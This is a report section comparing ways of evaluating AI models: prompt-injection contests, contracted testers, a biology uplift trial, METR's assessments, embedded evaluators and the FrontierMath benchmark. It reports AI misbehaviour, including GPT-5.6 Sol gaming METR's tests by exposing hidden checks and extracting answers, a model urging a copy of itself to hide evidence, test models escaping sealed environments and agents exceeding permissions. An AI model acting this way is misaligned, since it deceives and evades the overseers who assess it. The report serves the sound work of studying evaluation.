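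Risk also depends on how many people would try an attack and how much harm a success would cause. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to trick a shop's chatbot into giving a discount. If 10% succeed and each success costs $10, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. If 100 people a year try to make a bank's agent transfer money, and 0.1% succeed at a cost of $1 million each, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The bank's expected loss is 100 times the shop's, even though its attack success rate is only one-hundredth as high.

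Contests measure only one of these quantities. Contestants take part for fun, practice or prizes, while a thief would choose targets by their value. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* notes that the DEF CON report did not claim to settle how common such failures are. The organisers also found that harm doesn't require an attacker, because ordinary users who share their opinions and personal details may unintentionally lead a model to tell them what they want to hear. Far more people use chatbots this way than attack them, so this harm could be frequent even if it rarely earned points in a contest.

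Contest conditions can make attacks easier than they would be in practice. In the successor contest, contestants saw the whole conversation before planting their instructions, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off additional safety filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use, and describe them as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

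In other ways, the rules made success harder. Contestants couldn't adapt an attack while the agent was working, and most scenarios required the agent to hide what it had done. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the harmful action, but only about 53% of those also met the conditions for the agent's reply, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. An attacker who didn't care whether the victim noticed would have succeeded nearly twice as often. A real attacker might also have more time and money than someone competing for a share of $40,000.

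A model can also lower attackers' success rate by being less useful, and one that refused every request would have a perfect score. Gray Swan tried to account for this in its 2025 agent contest by giving prizes for harmless requests that models refused. LMSYS, which makes Arena, took a more radical view when it launched a public game about breaking models in 2024. It argued that models which are easy to persuade "are not worse", just easier to control, and that whether this is good depends on the use. That is reasonable for a model that writes fiction, but it doesn't apply to an agent that handles other people's medical records.

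### What contests do well

Contests can bring in ideas that a small team might not have. In the successor contest, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of attacks that worked in several scenarios with little change. Each of the four most widely effective groups came from a single contestant. A company that picked ten of the 464 contestants at random would have had about a 2% chance of including the person behind the largest group. A company would choose its testers more carefully, but it can't always know in advance who will have the useful idea.

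Gray Swan claims that public red-teaming provides information that "internal testing alone often misses". Its results make this plausible, since contestants broke every model in the 2025 agent contest, including some that developers had not yet released. However, Gray Swan did not compare the contestants' findings with those of internal teams on the same models, so the companies may already have known about some of the weaknesses.

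Contests also test many models under one set of rules. In the successor contest, Gray Swan gave the models random names and a different order for each contestant, so contestants couldn't target a company they disliked. Most models faced 130 to 160 contestants. DEF CON mixed filtered and unfiltered systems, which would have prevented such a comparison between models.

Dziemian and colleagues then ran the same 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, apart from some that certain models couldn't process. This removed most of the differences in effort. Claude Opus 4.5 again did best, with only 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the contest, but attacks on it succeeded 45% of the time, slightly less often than on two other models (51% and 53%). The contest's broad ordering therefore seems reliable, but the exact order of the weaker models is less so.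 The set of attacks still favoured some models, because most of the attacks had originally succeeded against the weaker ones.

The contest rankings also contain information that ordinary capability tests do not. Across the successor's models, attack success had a correlation of only −0.31 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The sample of 13 models is too small to distinguish this correlation from zero or to rule out a moderate relationship. But two models with GPQA scores of around 85% had attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%, a difference that a buyer couldn't have predicted from the science scores.

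The contests' educational benefits may outlast their results. Contestants learn how models fail, and some have gone on to paid work at Gray Swan. The MacArthur Foundation's *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI* summarises a study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which also found that red-teaming can teach people about the limits of AI tools. The study considered red-teaming more effective when it influences systems still in development, but a contest on finished models can be good training even if its results come too late to change them.

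### When nobody finds a failure

One confirmed violation disproves a claim that a model never breaks a certain rule, even if the contestant was unusual or wanted money. Self-selection is therefore much less of a problem in contests to find failures than in votes, where it can reverse the result.

The violation still has to be real, so the judging matters. A success may also be hard to repeat. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time, but far from always. A confirmed success therefore shows that the tested system can fail, but repeated trials are needed to estimate how often the same attack would work.

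A lack of successful attacks is much weaker evidence, because its value depends on how thoroughly people searched. In the successor contest, contestants failed to break Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37 scenarios. The contest's 12,000 attempts average about 324 per scenario. If 324 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.9%, using a 95% confidence limit. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The real uncertainty is greater, because some scenarios received fewer attempts and a small group of people made most of the attempts.

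The number of breaks also rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the successor contest. Contestants showed no sign of running out of them by the end, so a longer contest would probably have produced more. A company that wanted a clean record could hold a short contest with small prizes and report that nobody had found a serious problem.

The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* warns against rewarding the companies that report the fewest failures. It recommends asking how companies tested, which risks they covered and what they did with the findings. For a contest, readers need details such as the number of attempts in each scenario, the contestants' experience, the prizes and the safeguards in place. Finding no failures in ten hours of testing by beginners would mean much less than finding none in a month of attempts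 by people who had broken similar models before.

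## Paid and private testing by contracted evaluators

A company that recruits its own testers can choose people with relevant experience, give them weeks to work and tell them which dangers to look for. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). To test GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 people from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. The testers worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, whereas DEF CON's contestants had 50 minutes per session.

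### The case for paying chosen testers

Contracted testers can see much more of a model than the public can. Arena's visitors also try unreleased models, but they see only the answers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave outside laboratories early versions of GPT-5. Some tested models with the safeguards removed, and others could read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Reading it can expose sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly because it has recognised a test, whereas a voter would see only a poor answer.

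Developers never release some models to the public in the form that matters for assessing risk. They let METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, test the most capable models they were using internally for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Private testing also suits subjects that are too dangerous for an open contest. OpenAI invited biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. The specialists judged how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. A company could hardly offer such a model to everyone who signed up for a contest, and publishing the most successful conversations could help an attacker.

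Testing for some risks also requires work that nobody has a reason to do in a contest that pays for successful prompts. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could train it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. OpenAI did the retraining itself because few outsiders have the equipment. Over several weeks, outside reviewers examined the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

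OpenAI argues that evaluators should be paid because they need stable funding. It offers all of them money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results.

Fairness is another argument for paying testers. Someone who finds a flaw without pay does work that the company would otherwise have to buy, and the company profits from the improved product. Most of Gray Swan's contestants won no cash, although their attacks went to the developers. Unpaid testers may also take legal risks. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) contrasts them with testers of ordinary software, who have bug bounties (rewards for reported flaws) and some legal protection.

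The fairness argument for paying testers is stronger for a specialist who spends weeks on disturbing or dangerous material at a company's request than for someone who spends an evening trying to fool a chatbot for fun. Fairness also doesn't require the company to pay. A public fund could pay testers without making them dependent on the company whose model they judge.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

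In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

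The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing particles of a virus commonly used in laboratories. The chatbot group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

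The researchers took several precautions against bias. An independent statistician did the random assignment, and the staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers also registered the main measure in advance, so they couldn't switch to a more striking one later.

| | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
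| Rate assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

In the first row, the two groups differ by one successful participant. Two more successes in the chatbot group would have raised its success rate to 7.8%, above the other group's. The chatbot group's rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

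The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. If chatbots had doubled the odds of completing them, it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The result is good evidence against the large effect the researchers had planned for, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter.

Other measures suggest that the chatbots helped a little. People who used them grew cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a higher share of chatbot users reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. However, the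 researchers designed that analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the original one.

The chat logs help explain why the effect wasn't larger. Chatbots gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that text can't. About 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture of their work. Someone more skilled with chatbots might have learned more from them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

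The trial still measures risk more directly than a contest does. A contestant succeeds when a model gives forbidden instructions, even if nobody could follow them or anyone could find them with a search engine. Participants in the trial had to carry out the work, and the internet group showed how many people would have managed without a chatbot. A contest can estimate how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards, but estimating how much a person gains by doing so requires a comparison like this one.

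Random assignment also makes self-selection less of a problem. The participants were volunteers, and 81% were undergraduates, so they may have been unusually patient or curious. But such traits should have been about equally common in both groups, so they are unlikely to explain a difference between the groups. Those traits do limit how far the result applies to other people, including those who want to do harm.

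The trial left out several obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the steps separately instead of carrying out a whole project. The results also dated quickly, because GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks and the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Testing a chatbot's advice in a physical laboratory takes much longer than collecting votes on its answers.

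The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, was one of the funders and would presumably prefer a finding of low risk. It also had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The blind grading and advance registration would also have made it hard for a funder to steer the main result.

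### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated too often for the usual test to give a reliable result. In that test, a model attempts more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR uses the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time.

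GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task. In one case, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret checks METR would run on the final version. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depends heavily on how these attempts count:

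| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves six, fails six and cheats on eight. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the time horizon is longer than 16 hours. If the eight attempts are excluded, the rate is six out of 12, and the time horizon is about 16 hours.

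When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. This is why the interval in the second row is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

The usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for a company that wants to know whether it can trust the model with a day's work. But a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so the resulting figure of 11.3 hours could understate its ability. Counting an exploit as success could overstate it, because finding the answer in a file is weak evidence that the model could have written the program. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

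METR therefore based its main conclusion instead on the long-term trend in capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This outside judgment rested partly on the developer's own measurements.

A leaderboard would normally reduce all of this to a single score, but METR could publish all three estimates and explain why they differed. METR also had access to a less restricted version of the model, the model's raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's information about internal incidents. These incidents included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An Arena visitor who received only a finished program could not have known about any of this.

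METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. This is only moderate evidence, since a company can catch obvious misbehaviour and miss the kind a model hides well. METR acknowledged this, saying it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. It said that checking this would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

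### Who chooses, pays and edits

Private evaluation can be as limited in time and scale as a public contest. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks (METR, 2026). It worked without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

OpenAI's contracts also give it control over publication. Excerpts it has published require evaluators to get written approval before publishing research based on unreleased models, and the contract terms are confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR reported that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment had not changed the assessment's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the assessment as "robust formal oversight".

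An evaluator that refuses payment removes one conflict of interest but still needs access to developers' models. METR accepts no pay for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access and free use of their models. It lists 15 model evaluations up to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without their makers' involvement. Even if a developer promises that payment won't depend on results, it can choose another evaluator next time if it dislikes the findings.

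METR has nevertheless criticised a company it depends on for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These reviews show that an unpaid evaluator can disagree with a company in public, but they are weaker evidence about evaluators who need a company's fees to stay in business.

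Readers usually can't check private findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could at least disclose the removal and describe what was missing.

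Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. That is a plausible reason to withhold them, but outsiders must then trust METR's reading of the evidence. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator might well have reached a different estimate. Giving a second evaluator the same private data would allow some replication without making the data public.

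The laboratory trial would be easier to repeat because Hong and colleagues published their methods. The main obstacles are cost and time. A trial of the same size would require 153 people for 156 scheduled hours each, or nearly 24,000 hours in total.

Private tests can also cause harm. In 2026, models in security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly sealed environments and into the systems of real organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

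Access to internal records is of limited use to evaluators who don't have enough time to read them. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated the OpenAI case, but they had only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which by the researchers' own account had much worse judgment than human researchers.

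### The September pledges on embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. Later that month, leading American AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that encouraged them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

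Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, a nonprofit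 that works on biological risks, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI took longer to settle its terms. In October it dismissed three employees, citing violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

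On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and test its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
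| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal tests of models' behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

The rules on talking to staff show how different these terms are from ordinary employment. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

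Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that talking to employees matters because they can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the approved list. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

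Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, because an employee can ordinarily talk to colleagues without having each one approved. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes considerably closer to what both companies promised in September.

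## FrontierMath: hidden problems and internal benchmarks

A benchmark with hidden questions requires readers to trust the evaluator's account of the evidence, as a private assessment does, even though its result looks like an ordinary exam score. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, is an unusually well-documented example because Epoch AI has published the main terms of its contract with OpenAI and a record of its corrections.

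### What secrecy protects

Secrecy is meant to keep test questions out of training data, where a model could memorise the answers. A model that can solve 40 of 100 problems and has memorised the answers to half of the other 60 will score 70. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones.

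Hiding the questions does less to stop a developer from testing many versions and keeping the best, as companies could on Arena, because the developer needs only the scores to choose. Some organisers therefore keep a hold-out set for a separate check. Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, gives contestants feedback on one set of data and bases the final ranking on another that they never see.

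Keeping the problems secret prevents outsiders from looking for ambiguous questions, wrong answers or faulty grading. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, where the company could record them. Epoch AI ran one DeepSeek model through a different hosting company for this reason.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

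In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a benchmark of math problems that would take a specialist hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and other mathematicians reviewed them. Each problem had to be unpublished and have an answer that a program could check, such as a large number, with less than a 1% chance of a correct guess. None of the six leading models that Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

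OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for a hold-out set that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly and written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

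Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. Even then, it did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see them. Most of the mathematicians had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder. The contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, so it only partly explains why many didn't know.

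OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems, and people at the company said they had not used them to train or guide o3. Outsiders could not check this, and the hold-out set that might have helped them do so was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score.

### The two scores for o3

At the December launch, OpenAI's Mark Chen said o3 could get "over 25%" on FrontierMath with "aggressive test-time compute", meaning a lot of computing power spent on each answer. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version OpenAI had released and got about 10%, as Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports.

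According to Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, the announcement had contained two scores for o3, one of at least 25% and one of 10% or less. Epoch AI's result therefore agreed with the lower one. Glazer said that Epoch AI didn't know what the higher score meant, and was "pretty sure" that the public couldn't get such performance from the model.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, and it tested on 180 problems while Epoch AI used 290. The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if the 290 problems included the earlier 180, and all 29 correct answers were among those 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on the earlier set. Only OpenAI and Epoch AI had the problems, so no one else could run o3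 on both sets and measure the difference.

### What the hold-out set can detect

Epoch AI later added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, and named the original 300 Tiers 1–3. It made 12 problems public and uses the rest for scoring. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI could see of these private problems. OpenAI had every private problem in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to all but 53. In Tier 4, it had 28 problems with their solutions, but not the other 20 problems. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model.

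| | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its model should have scored higher in the first column. It did in Tiers 1–3, but in Tier 4 it scored much higher on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

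The hold-out set is too small to rule out a modest advantage. Comparing the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 with the 237 others gives a difference in scores with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If having the solutions had added ten points to OpenAI's score, this comparison would usually have missed it. OpenAI also had the text of the 53 held-out problems, so it could have paid someone to solve them.

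### Errors in 42% of the problems

At the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected a faulty grader for one Tier 4 problem and a mistake in the text of another, and changed several models' scores. In May an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human reviewers then checked the problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. The counts below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

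| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The review found about eight times as many errors as the original estimate implied. The two figures may be based on different definitions of an error, but that is unlikely to account for a gap this large.

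The errors had made the benchmark look harder than it was. GPT-5.4 Pro failed 30 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, and as many as 19 of those failures may have been on faulty problems. Earlier, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* had looked at which problems any model had ever solved. GPT-5 had solved 46% in at least one of 32 attempts, and only one of those had not been solved in any other run. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the models were approaching a limit, but errors in the answer key probably accounted for some of that limit.

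Publishing every FrontierMath problem would have let rival developers and independent mathematicians look for the errors, but it might not have exposed them quickly, because few people can check mathematics at this level. Outsiders began auditing the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam within months. But one of FrontierMath's public sample problems also contained a mistake, and Epoch AI corrected it only in January 2026, almost a year after the date of that public set. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written.

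As with Humanity's Last Exam, errors in the original answer key could still help expose leaks. Epoch AI could check whether OpenAI's models gave those wrong answers more often on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the others.

### The hardest tier becomes saturated

Scores rose quickly on the corrected problems. In Epoch AI's June 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the company's new model. The more precise figure was 97.6%, which matches solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

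On 12 September, Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. A saturated test has too few unsolved questions left to separate the best models.

Leaked solutions are an unlikely explanation for these scores. Anthropic had no special access to the problems, yet its model led in June. OpenAI had not received 20 of the original Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI removed only seven problems from the tier, so at least 13 of the remaining problems were still withheld from OpenAI unless its access had changed. If Astra missed only one problem, it solved at least 12 of those 13. Earlier tests may have sent the withheld questions to OpenAI's servers, but not their solutions.

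Secrecy therefore seems to have kept answers out of training data, which was its main purpose. The scores are still only as meaningful as the problems, and a correct final answer doesn't show how a model found it. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding the paper is a useful research skill, but it isn't the mathematical reasoning the author meant to test.

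With only 41 problems in Tier 4, each answer also changes the score by about 2.4 percentage points. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI's launch page first gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a Tier 4 score of 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. Those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, software and test run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates.

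### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, propose a compromise between open and secret benchmarks: keeping a benchmark's content private but publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, and the rules for grading answers and combining the results. The design is a statement of what the benchmark is supposed to measure, with evidence that it does so.

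Truong and colleagues hold up the SAT, the American college admissions test, as a model. Its questions are confidential, but the College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, and outside specialists review the test. The American standards institute NIST similarly hides the images it uses to test face recognition but publishes detailed reports, including on errors that affect some groups more than others. NIST also has no product to sell. Truong and colleagues are more worried about Scale AI's private leaderboards, because the company also sells training data to AI developers, and that data might resemble its test tasks.

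They also draw on economic theory. If developers know that a benchmark gives most of its weight to coding, they will concentrate on coding. If they know only that the organiser will choose between two sets of weights, they have a reason to work on everything. But some of the research they cite finds that secrecy can backfire when some participants know more about a hidden test than others, because those participants can improve more easily, whatever their underlying ability. FrontierMath created this inequality by giving one developer most of the problems.

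In other respects, FrontierMath comes close to the proposal. Epoch AI publishes the subject areas, the instructions to models, the scoring code, 12 sample problems and a record of corrections. As evidence of quality, it also published an estimate that one problem in 20 had an error. That estimate was badly wrong, but readers couldn't have known without seeing the problems. A benchmark with a public design and private content therefore needs an independent auditor who can see that content. Truong and colleagues mention third-party audits as a source of trust, but under the original contract an auditor of FrontierMath would have needed OpenAI's written permission to see the problems.

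The proposal is also inconsistent about scoring, listing the grading rules as private but elsewhere including scoring criteria and methods in the public design. Hiding the grading rules would make the grader harder to exploit, but it would also make a faulty grader, like the one Epoch AI corrected in January 2026, harder to notice. For a test with definite answers, it seems better to publish the grading code and hide only the answers.

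Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark avoids much of this problem because it has no answer key to protect. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, models had to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that no one had resolved by August 2026. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step, so anyone can check a successful proof. Each of five models had a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. The remaining risk is that a conjecture was mistranslated into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges that errors may exist, particularly since AI translated 18 of the 68. Few other subjects have open questions whose answers a computer can verify.

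### Developers' internal benchmarks

Companies also build tests that outsiders can't run. They have good reason to, since public benchmarks rarely cover a company's own products or the ways its models have failed, and a company that has just had an incident can hardly wait for someone else to write a test. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the released product, and Astra in none.

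Outsiders can't tell from the percentages alone how much to conclude, because that depends on the number of cases, how closely they resemble real work, and whether OpenAI used similar cases in training. As in a red-teaming contest, finding no failures in 30 cases is much weaker evidence than finding none in 1,000.

Forlini describes a similar problem with OpenAI's internal hallucination test, which measures how often a model makes things up. Astra's rate on the launch page went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel, a co-author of the hybrid proposal, and Mike Hardy told her that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. Without that number, readers couldn't judge whether the change was within the normal range of error.

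Epoch AI compared companies' reported results on GPQA, the test of difficult science questions, with its own runs and found that most agreed closely, so developers don't necessarily inflate their scores. But GPQA is available to outsiders, so a company that exaggerates is likely to be caught, a deterrent that internal benchmarks lack.

Anthropic's index of AI-led research, published in September 2026, has the further problem that the company's own models did the rating. The index estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Only Anthropic has the records needed to measure this, and it needs to know how much of its research it has handed over to its models.

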